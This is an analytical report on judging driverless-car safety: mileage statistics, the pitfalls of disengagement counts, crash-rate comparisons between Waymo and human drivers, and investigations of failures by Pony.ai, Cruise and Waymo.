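The same calculation applies if the company moves the cars to another city. Human death rates also vary from place to place. In 2025, NHTSA estimated 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island and 1.59 in New Mexico. Showing that the cars match Rhode Island's drivers would take 637 million miles without a death, compared with 188 million for New Mexico's. Testing on New Mexico's roads but using the Rhode Island rate would make the cars look worse than they were, and doing the reverse would make them look better.

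### A fault shared by the whole fleet

The Poisson calculation also assumes that failures are independent. Salako (2022) points out in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that an assessor may have reason to doubt this assumption. Even a single car can fail repeatedly for the same reason. A sudden change in driving conditions may cause a series of mistakes, as Salako and Zhao (2022) note in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, or an initial error may corrupt the software's internal state and make further errors more likely.

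Research has found that in some situations a spotless test record should give an assessor less confidence than a record with some failures. One plausible reason is that a few isolated failures are evidence that failures do not come in clusters, while a spotless record gives no evidence either way.

Clustering is a greater danger in a fleet because the cars run the same software. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and has a fault that only a certain kind of map error triggers. Such an error occurs about once every ten years and causes crashes that kill 20 people in a day. That averages two deaths per 100 million miles, nearly twice the human rate.

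If these deaths were independent, the fleet would have only a 0.4% chance of driving 275 million miles without one. But the fleet drives that far in less than three years, and there is about a 76% chance that no such map error occurs in that time, so this dangerous fleet would usually pass the test.

Adding cars would make the test less likely to reveal the error. A fleet ten times as large would finish its 275 million miles in about three months, with a 97% chance of never encountering the error. To rule out a trigger that occurs once in ten years, the rule of three requires 30 years of operation, however many cars take part. Human drivers differ in that one person's lapse of attention does not cause thousands of others to make the same mistake on the same day.

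### Frequent events as a stand-in for rare ones

Disengagements seem to allow reliability to be assessed over far fewer miles. Hong and colleagues used them as a measure of reliability partly because responsibility for a collision can be hard to determine. Waymo's 224 disengagements in 2.7 million miles were enough to estimate its disengagement rate to within about 13%. At the death rate for human drivers, the same distance would produce an average of 0.03 deaths.

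The rates of the two events are related by

deaths per mile = disengagements per mile × deaths per disengagement.

A fall in disengagements implies a proportional fall in deaths only if the ratio of deaths to disengagements stays the same across software versions. The ratio must also be the same in the place where the company measured it and the place where it makes its claim.

Estimating the death rate from a more frequent event also requires knowing the ratio between the two. Measuring that ratio to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, as many as measuring the death rate directly. Counting the frequent event therefore reduces the miles needed only if the ratio comes from another source, such as another fleet or ordinary traffic, and there is good reason to think it applies to the fleet being tested.

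Disengagements do not meet these conditions. Besides the needless takeovers, Zhao and colleagues point to dangers that neither the car nor the driver notices and that cause no harm. If drivers pay less attention as the software improves, fewer takeovers could mean either a better car or a less watchful driver. The ratio measured in testing also depends on how well the test driver prevents crashes, so it cannot apply to a car without a test driver.

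Disengagement trends can still help a company plan its testing. Zhao and colleagues fitted forecasting models to 51 months of Waymo's data and recommended the models for that purpose, but not for deciding whether a car was safe.

A safety claim sometimes needs only an upper limit on the ratio. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an example for automatic emergency braking from ISO 21448, an international safety standard. The example requires that the system brake needlessly no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. This in effect treats every needless stop as a collision, which is too strict but errs on the safe side. The same approach wouldn't work for disengagements, because every test fleet in California would fail if each disengagement were treated as a death.

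Police-reported crashes are a better stand-in for deaths, at least for human drivers. The United States had 163 police-reported crashes for each fatal crash in 2023 and 170 in 2024. The ratio could be quite different for driverless cars. Speeding played a part in 29% of US traffic deaths in 2024, so cars that obey the speed limit might have fewer deaths per crash, while cars that sometimes fail to detect pedestrians might have more.

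## Crash rates of driverless cars compared with human drivers

Waymo's driverless cars have crashed much less often per mile than human drivers on city streets in the same areas. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by auto insurers, estimated that they had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries. Both figures depend heavily on the human crash rate that researchers use for comparison. Waymo has not driven enough miles to show whether its cars also cause fewer deaths, and most other companies do not publish the mileage needed to calculate any crash rate.

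### How to build a fair comparison

Comparing crash rates requires only crash counts and miles driven for the driverless fleet and for human drivers, but choosing which crashes and miles to include is harder. Crash rates differ between cities and even between districts of one city, so researchers take the human figures from the places where the driverless cars operate. They also match the type of road and, if they can, the type of vehicle. A national average would combine downtown traffic with rural highways and heavy trucks.

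Crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers must also use the same unit. National crash totals count a collision between two cars once, so researchers should compare a company's crashed cars with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes. Waymo explains this problem on its safety data page and gives national figures for 2022 of 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

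Unreported crashes are more difficult to correct for. According to IIHS, about half of human drivers' crashes and a third of those with injuries are never reported to the police, whereas companies risk penalties if they fail to report a driverless car's crash. Researchers can add an estimate of the missing crashes to the human figure or remove from the company's record the crashes an ordinary person would not have reported. Some count only crashes in which an airbag deployed, because these are harder to overlook, but that leaves a much smaller sample.

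Driverless cars can appear to crash more or less often than human drivers, depending on which crashes are counted. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo reported 372 crashes on public roads with nobody at the wheel, over about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so the driverless cars appear to crash 83% more often. But only 64 of the 372 crashes were serious enough that a person might have reported them to the police. Counting only those gives 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate.

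Comparing mismatched rates can also make autonomous vehicles look safer than human drivers. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives a rate of 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, slightly below a national figure of about 2.1 police-reported crashes. The incidents came from several jurisdictions and included near misses, while the miles came only from California. The researchers warned about both problems. The two rates also differ in unit, because the national figure counts crashes rather than crashed vehicles.

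### The Insurance Institute's study

The 64 crashes come from Teoh and colleagues, who reviewed 736 federally reported crashes from 2021 to 2024. For each crash, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They counted the 80 crashes with a clear "yes" and the 79 with a "maybe" as police-reportable, which together made up 22% of the total.

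They counted every crash with an airbag deployment. They judged that a report was unlikely if someone complained of pain but left the scene. They also considered why a vehicle had needed a tow truck, because a light bump can disable an AV's sensors. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found evidence that tows are a poor measure of severity for these cars. In federal reports up to 2026, tow trucks removed only the AV after 791 crashes and the other vehicle after 159, although the AV was usually the stationary one. Operators apparently send a truck whenever a car cannot continue on its own.

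The institute's judgments varied plausibly by crash type. Its researchers considered 72% of T-bone crashes, in which one vehicle hits the side of another, possibly police-reportable, but only 11% of sideswipes between vehicles traveling in the same direction and 7% of backing crashes.

The human benchmark uses police data from California, Arizona and Texas, restricted to the four urban areas where Waymo ran driverless cars. It excludes freeways, which those cars did not use at the time. It includes all vehicle types because passenger vehicles account for more than 90% of urban miles. It covers 901,525 crash involvements in about 222 billion miles.

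The table shows the results by city. The 95% intervals for individual cities come from an exact Poisson calculation, and the interval for the total comes from the study.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
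| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher | 87% lower to 3.7 times as high |
| Total | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |

The Austin result is nearly meaningless because it comes from only two crashes. The San Francisco result narrowly rules out equal crash rates for Waymo's cars and human drivers.

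With 64 crashes, the simple formula for a crash rate's margin of error works well:

(64 ± 1.96 × √64) / 49.957 million miles = 0.97 to 1.60 per million.

That is 24% to 39% of the human rate. Teoh and colleagues used a method better suited to ratios and got 25% to 40%. The human data include so many crashes that they add almost no uncertainty. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the overall difference, but the interval does not account for errors in the benchmark or in the researchers' judgments.

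Pooling the four cities could have distorted the result, because Waymo drove more than half its miles in Phoenix, while human drivers drove about as much in Los Angeles as in Phoenix. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles lowers the human benchmark from 4.06 to 3.84, which puts Waymo's rate 67% below it instead of 68%.

The federal mileage estimates for human drivers may be a source of error. From 2023 to 2024, the estimate for Phoenix fell from 24.3 to 19.8 billion miles, while the estimate for San Francisco rose from 8.2 to 10.5 billion. Teoh and colleagues suspected an error or a change in state reporting. If mileage had stayed at its 2023 level in both places, Waymo's advantage would be 75% in Phoenix and 41% in San Francisco.

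### Which crashes the cars avoid

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Waymo rate as a share of the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 9% (2% to 37%) |
| Another vehicle ran into the Waymo car from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 60% (35% to 103%) |
| T-bone or angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 39% (26% to 59%) |
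| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 23% (12% to 45%) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 15% (6% to 40%) |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 24% (3% to 169%) |
| Cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 119% (38% to 369%) |

The first two rows cover only crashes between two vehicles, and some categories overlap. Waymo's advantage was largest in crashes that a driver can most easily prevent alone, such as running into the car ahead, and smaller in crashes where another driver ran into the Waymo car. The researchers judged that Waymo's car was or might have been the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. The sample is too small to support useful conclusions about pedestrians or cyclists.

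Jang found a similar pattern by comparing the mix of crash types, without using mileage. In fairly serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle struck them. Human drivers strike and are struck equally often. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path also made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers'. The sample included Cruise, but 79% of the driverless crashes were Waymo's. Like other studies that use only crash data, Jang's can't show how often the cars crash.

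### Waymo's papers and data releases

Waymo's own researchers had published comparisons in a peer-reviewed journal before the institute's study. One covered 7.1 million driverless miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than for human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues extended the work to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* and divided the crashes into eleven types. "Rider-only" is Waymo's term for driving without a human driver, whether or not a passenger is on board.

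Waymo uses the same methods for the figures on its website. It takes its crashes from the reports it files with NHTSA and its human benchmark from state police records for passenger vehicles on streets other than freeways. It counts only crashes in which something touched its car, because police data do not list vehicles that made no contact, even if their behavior led to a crash. It also leaves out crashes in which its car was legally parked.

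Waymo assumes, based on a national estimate, that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, and raises their injury crash rate accordingly. It makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries. It also weights the human crash rate in each district by the share of Waymo's driving that takes place there.

In September 2026, Waymo released results for 271.3 million miles driven through June. The last three months of that period added 50.7 million miles, slightly more than the institute's entire study covered.

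| Outcome | Waymo rate per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The larger sample fills some of the gaps in the institute's study. Waymo counted 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected from its benchmark, and 7 that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected. The difference was much smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 compared with 169 expected, and these made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

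Without the correction for unreported injuries, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

The weighting by district has a large effect in San Francisco. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes there, the largest among its five cities, while the institute's study found that San Francisco had the smallest clear reduction in police-reportable crashes. Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. The institute's data give 1.28, or 1.88 with the correction for unreported injuries that Waymo uses. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the rates from the two sources differ by about 3% or less once both include that correction.

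The likely reason is that the institute's San Francisco area includes Oakland and other nearby places, while Waymo's cars mostly stayed in the city during the years of that study. Adjusting for this is sensible, but it accounts for a good part of Waymo's headline figure. The reduction in injury crashes would be about 68% instead of 82% with the institute's human rates for the four areas, corrected for unreported injuries and weighted by Waymo's miles. The 68% matches the institute's figure for police-reportable crashes only by coincidence.

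Waymo has also worked with Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, to compare insurance claims, which do not depend on whether anyone called the police. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles. They had 86% and 90% fewer, respectively, than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety equipment.

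### Slower roads and empty cars

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports several objections. One, from Henry Liu, an engineer who leads the University of Michigan's center for transportation technology, is that Waymo has driven mostly on urban streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Both the institute and Waymo also left freeways out of the human figures, so their absence does not bias the comparison, but the results do not apply to freeways. Freeways accounted for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the institute's areas. Waymo said in 2026 that it had too few freeway miles for a comparison, and California barred it from the state's freeways that November.

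Even with freeways excluded, Waymo's cars and human drivers use different mixes of roads. Nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. About a fifth of the human crashes happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, where Waymo had none. Researchers cannot correct for this difference because nobody has data on human mileage by speed limit. Slow, crowded streets could well have more crashes per mile but fewer serious ones. If so, the comparison would make Waymo look too good on injuries and too bad on minor crashes.

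Waymo replies that it compares its cars with people driving in the same districts. This accounts for much of the difference in conditions, but not all of it, because a district can contain both a quiet side street and a fast arterial road. The benchmark also uses annual mileage, so it cannot adjust for the time of day.

Driverless cars also travel empty between passengers, so their crashes may injure fewer people. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that for this reason alone he would expect robotaxis to cause a third as much harm to occupants as ordinary taxis. He assumed that a robotaxi carries nobody half the time and one passenger the other half, while a taxi always has a driver and carries one passenger half the time.

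In the institute's data, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Of these, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with someone on board. Counting crashes of unknown severity as injury crashes for both Waymo and human drivers gives Waymo an injury crash rate 75% lower than that of human drivers. The rate would still be 66% lower if the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the others, so empty cars explain part of Waymo's advantage but not most of it.

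Jang examined the same problem in serious crashes of all companies' driverless cars. Injuries occurred in 28% of these crashes, compared with 66% for human drivers. When someone was in the driverless car, the share of crashes with injuries was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. This correction is imperfect because cars with passengers may travel at different times and on different routes from empty ones.

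Airbag deployments are a better check because a Waymo car's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Waymo points out that crashes that set off airbags fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. The institute's main figure of 68% also includes crashes without injuries, so empty cars have little effect on it.

### Company data and human judgment

Liu told Zipper that he had not seen an unbiased, transparent analysis of AV safety and that Waymo chose what to share. Waymo answered that it publishes its crash and location data. Anyone can download the federal report number of each crash, the miles driven in each area and the data behind the human benchmark. Outsiders can repeat the calculation, but they still have to rely on the company's mileage figures.

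Errors in the mileage could overturn the institute's result only if Waymo had reported three times the distance it actually drove, since human drivers would have 64 crashes in about 16 million miles. Waymo also has to report crashes by law, and other people usually know about a crash with injuries. Noah Goodall, a traffic engineer who has studied rear-end crashes, said in Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* that Waymo had "been the best of the companies doing this".

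Hand coding leaves more room for disagreement. The researchers coded 39 of the 64 crashes as only "maybe" reportable. Without those 39, Waymo's rate would be 0.50 per million miles, or 88% below the human rate. For the two rates to be equal, the researchers would have had to misjudge 139 (45%) of the 308 crashes they considered too minor to report.

Jang repeated the exercise by having a language model apply a written version of the "reasonable person" test. On a sample restricted in the same way as the institute's, the model classified 26.8% of crashes as possibly reportable, compared with the institute's 21.6%. If Waymo's 64 crashes rose in proportion, its rate would be 61% below the human rate. The model's classification changed in 18% of cases when Jang added or altered details that should not have mattered. Of the crashes with injuries, it classified 7.5% as too minor to report because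 the company's narrative omitted the injury. Human coders who rely on the text face the same problem.

Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, has argued that a company should not claim its cars are safe without explaining how much remote staff help them. Waymo replied that the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance and found that it followed industry best practice. That reply leaves open how often the cars need help. A crash rate measures the safety of the whole service, including its remote staff, so their help does not make the published rate wrong. But the rate might change if each worker had to look after more cars, or if many cars needed help at once.

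Koopman and Liu also object to combining miles driven by different software versions. Koopman suggested that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo replies that recent miles dominate its totals because its fleet has grown quickly, and that research on other safety technology also combines different versions. Waymo reported the same 82% injury reduction at 170 million miles and at 271 million. Because these are running totals, a recent change for the worse would show up only gradually.

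Even in a correct comparison, the average driver is a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues wrote that a crash rate below this average does not by itself mean that a driverless car is safe. They still considered the average driver a reasonable benchmark for judging how replacing ordinary driving with robotaxis affects traffic safety. A comparison with only sober, attentive drivers would require their mileage, which is not available.

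### Deaths

Matthew Raifman, a traffic safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made a comparison based on fatal crashes that was much less favorable to Waymo. After about 127 million miles, the company's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes, although Waymo was not directly responsible for either. That is one fatal crash per 64 million miles, while Americans drive around 80 million miles for each death.

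Waymo's figure includes fatal crashes that other drivers caused, so it is again fairer to compare it with the number of human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes than with the number of deaths. In the institute's data, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on ordinary streets, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about 2.8 over Waymo's 127 million miles. Waymo's cars were in two, which is slightly fewer, but with so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could be from less than a tenth of the human rate to more than twice that rate.

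Koopman estimated that a clear comparison would need about 2 billion miles. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo would take more than eight years to drive that far, though its fleet is still growing. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, agreed that the company did not yet have enough miles to draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

Waymo therefore combines deaths with serious injuries. Its cars had about three such crashes in 271.3 million miles, where the benchmark predicts 58. A difference that large is hard to attribute to chance. But Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports, and if it cannot get a report before publication, it lists the case as unknown and does not count it. The count could therefore be too low, although dozens of crashes would have to be missing to remove the difference.

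Fault also matters when comparing crash rates. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reviewed 45 serious crashes from a period ending in mid-2025. In the one most clearly attributable to Waymo, a front wheel came off a car in Austin and the passenger suffered a minor injury. Crash rates that ignore fault are still useful, because a good driver avoids some collisions that would have been someone else's fault.

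### Cruise, Tesla and Zoox

For most other companies, missing mileage data is a bigger obstacle to calculating a crash rate than small fleets. A company with no police-reportable crashes would need only about 740,000 driverless miles to show with 95% confidence that its crash rate was below the human rate of 4.06 per million miles.

Researchers could study Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, through filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco and found that test cars with a driver on board crashed about as often as human Uber drivers. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than either group, while Cruise's crashed significantly more often than either, under both its testing and deployment permits.

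The institute's data are consistent with this result but cannot confirm it. Cruise had 41 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation, 38 of them in 2023. Waymo had 16 that year, over 9.1 million miles. The researchers judged that Cruise's car was or might have been the main contributor in 22% of its crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo's. With so few crashes, that difference could easily be due to chance.

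In January 2026, an IIHS spokesperson told Zipper that there was not enough data on Tesla's or Zoox's robotaxi service to draw any conclusions. Both services were small and operated in far fewer cities than Waymo's. The institute found ten police-reportable crashes of Zoox vehicles between 2021 and 2024, but none was listed as driverless, so they reveal little about the company's robotaxis. Individual crashes of Tesla's robotaxis are public, such as the one at a pothole in Dallas, but a crash rate cannot be calculated without mileage.

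### What disengagement counts had suggested

Disengagement rates did not predict the later difference between Waymo's and Cruise's crash rates. Hong and colleagues estimated that by November 2019 the two companies' test cars had about the same disengagement rate. Once both companies ran cars without drivers in San Francisco, Cruise's crashed more often than human drivers and Waymo's crashed less often. Both companies changed their software and expanded their service in the intervening years, which could explain some of this mismatch. But the disengagement rates also measured a car and a test driver working together, and both companies later removed the test driver.

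In the last reports, Zoox's test cars went three times as far between disengagements as Waymo's, but Zoox currently has no driverless crash rate against which to check that ranking.

Waymo's test cars averaged one disengagement every 19,000 miles in 2025, and its driverless cars averaged one police-reportable crash every 780,000 miles between 2021 and 2024. Disengagements were therefore about 40 times as frequent per mile as these crashes.

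## Investigations of failures in driverless fleets

Counts of crashes and disengagements leave out how a failure unfolded and whether the backup worked. Regulators, companies and accident investigators have published enough detail about a few driverless car failures to follow events step by step. Several of these failures caused no collision, so crash rates exclude them. The cars had no test driver on board, so the backup was sometimes a remote worker or a police officer who happened to be there.

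These cases are evidence of how such failures happen, but not of how often. They became known because someone was badly hurt, a camera was running or a regulator was already paying attention. Waymo appears in most of them, but it also does most of the driverless driving.

### A false alarm that switched off the driving system

In October 2021 a driverless test car run by Pony.ai hit a center divider and a traffic sign. A policy report by the California Resilient and Innovative Mobility Initiative, quoted by the California State Assembly, explains that the car's computers had produced a tiny discrepancy of the kind that arises when a computer rounds off a decimal. The discrepancy had no effect on the driving, but one diagnostic function could mistake such a discrepancy for a sign that the car had lost track of its position. The automated driving system shut down, and the car crashed within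 2.5 seconds.

The fault was in the monitoring of Pony.ai's car, and a shutdown meant as protection left nothing steering it. Switching off after a doubtful reading is a sensible design when a test driver is at the wheel. Waymo's test drivers took 0.90 seconds on average to respond to such alerts in 2016, which would have left 1.6 of the 2.5 seconds for steering and braking. Without a driver, a false alarm can be as dangerous as a real fault. Jha and colleagues had assumed in their fault injection experiments that a backup system would handle crashes of the driving software, but Pony.ai's car had no backup that worked in time.

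Pony.ai corrected the code immediately and recalled the three vehicles running it. NHTSA accepted the correction as sufficient. The policy report says the DMV revoked the company's permit, but "suspended" seems more accurate. The Assembly writes that the department later reinstated the permit, on condition that a safety driver was on board, then suspended it "again" in a dispute over the company's test drivers.

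### Cruise's second movement after a collision

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

A driverless car has to reach a minimal risk condition after a collision, and pulling out of the traffic lane is normally good practice. In this case, pulling out was safe only if the software had established where the pedestrian was. If the car had stayed still, it would have blocked the lane but not dragged the pedestrian.

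A crash count would record the Cruise crash as one collision, started by another driver. Simulation could also miss the most important part, which is the further harm Cruise's car did after the impact. Waymo's method for rerunning takeovers, for example, estimates the risk of injury from the speed and angle of the impact.

Regulators also had trouble getting complete information about the crash. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV took away Cruise's permit after claims that it had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging began. The Assembly calls the action a revocation in one passage and a suspension in another. The difference had little practical effect, because Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver, and General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi service.

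The DMV had already had warnings about Cruise. In August 2023, days after the state's utilities regulator let the company run its service around the clock, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck. At the time the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. This reduced the number of cars that could cause such incidents, but the remaining cars ran the same software.

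### Stopped cars as obstacles

In January 2023, San Francisco's county transportation authority reported to the utilities regulator a series of 911 calls about driverless cars blocking traffic. The cars had stood in a lane for anywhere from minutes to hours. The authority thought the calls covered only a fraction of the stops, because most came late at night, when few people were around to notice. The known cases were concentrated downtown and on streets with buses, bicycle routes or a record of severe crashes.

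A large power cut in December 2025 darkened traffic signals in San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the road at many places at once. The cars eventually completed their trips and returned to their depot, according to the California State Assembly, and Waymo has since updated the software to handle signals better during a blackout. Before the new reporting rules, the DMV learned of stranded cars only from social media and the news, so it had no company reports to help it count the cars or work out how long they had blocked the streets.

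The Assembly cites the power cut as an example of vehicle immobilization, but Waymo's cars may not have met the definition, which may exclude cars that drive off by themselves after a long wait. In a similar power cut, stopped cars could therefore block streets across the city and still produce few of the reports that California now requires.

Remote assistance can also make a blockage worse, because one group of people serves the whole fleet. Suppose a company has 500 cars on the road and ten assistants. Each car normally needs an answer once every two hours, and each answer takes half a minute. This work keeps about two assistants busy. Then the power fails, and each car needs an answer after every five minutes of driving. Ten assistants can give 20 answers a minute, so each car gets one about every 25 minutes, driving for five of those minutes and waiting for 20.

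At any moment, about 400 of the 500 cars would be stopped, although no car had broken down and no assistant had made a mistake. The company would need around 50 assistants to keep the fleet moving. Neither a test with a few cars nor years of normal service would expose this problem.

A stopped car can also endanger people because they don't know whether it will move. In its December 2025 letter to the DMV, SFMTA described firefighters arriving at an overturned vehicle with injured people inside. As many as five or six AVs had stopped close by. The crew could not tell whether the cars would stay still, so they built barriers to protect themselves and the patients. At another emergency, AVs drove too close to the scene and could not leave, reportedly because the emergency crews or their equipment were too close to the cars.

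The DMV had proposed requiring driverless cars to have an indicator, visible from outside, showing that they would remain stopped. It dropped the requirement after companies objected. State law requires companies to connect emergency workers to a remote assistant within 30 seconds. But SFMTA complained that companies only had to certify that they would meet this standard, not report how often they did. It also complained that no standard limited how long companies could take to send someone to the scene.

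### School buses and a wrong answer from a remote assistant

In the fall of 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Typically, the car stopped or began to stop, then drove on too soon. Waymo explained why in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo's software had long included features to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and these had not caused the problem before. A software release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. As a result, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on to clear the path.

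The first known case was on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and continued past it. Waymo found this case through its own monitoring. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified the cause. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, the last on November 14. None of the cars had hit anyone.

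During the same period, Atlanta's public schools reported six illegal passes of stopped school buses, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. The school district in Austin, Texas, had videos of 20 illegal passes, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*. That is more than the 12 citations in Waymo's filing, so some passes either drew no citation or were not linked to this fault by Waymo.

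In one of the Austin cases, a student had just crossed in front of a car and was still in the road when the car passed a bus. Government Technology quotes the district's complaint that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended". Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. The company refused because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo said its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

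On January 12, 2026, about a month after the recall, another Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin, this time because of a person's mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, published a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The empty car came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its system then sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

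Six vehicles passed the bus that morning, and people were driving five of them. The Waymo car had correctly stopped, but it drove on because of the remote assistant's answer. The case also limits what one can conclude from the recall, because an update can stop the software from overriding its own decision to wait but does not address a wrong answer from outside the car. The board has not yet determined the probable cause.

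### Waymo's cars in freeway work zones

Waymo's freeway failures began in Phoenix on April 11, 2026, when one of its cars drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered an active construction zone.

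This chronology comes from Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo attributes the entries to the system failing to recognize the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reprints a passenger's post about the same evening's driving. The passenger wrote that the car had "blasted through cones", swerved around trucks and driven away from the police, and that there was nothing a rider could do. This is one person's account, but it conveys the danger better than the filing's brief description of cars passing between cones.

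Waymo took its cars off freeways and recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. The new version was meant to recognize construction zones more reliably, give them more weight relative to other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only where the system detected a possible construction zone. Waymo also made remote assistants better able to help cars that had entered a construction zone. The company began returning to freeways on June 25, and Barmann reported on July 30 that Bay Area service would resume within days.

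The failures recurred about three months later. On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes video in which an officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it down. San Francisco had warned the DMV about similar behavior almost a year earlier. In its December 2025 letter, SFMTA wrote that AVs drove around officers trying to close a lane, and that police escorting dignitaries had to park one motorcycle in front of each AV to hold it in place.

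The DMV restricted Waymo on November 11 and announced the restriction on November 17. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit. A spokesperson quoted in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) called the driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and cited repeated entries into work zones where people and equipment were present. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the agency reached this conclusion despite the earlier corrective actions.

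Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. This is relevant but weak evidence of safety, because a construction worker on foot has little protection from a car at freeway speed. The company's low crash rate is not a rebuttal either, since Waymo calculated it from driving on other streets.

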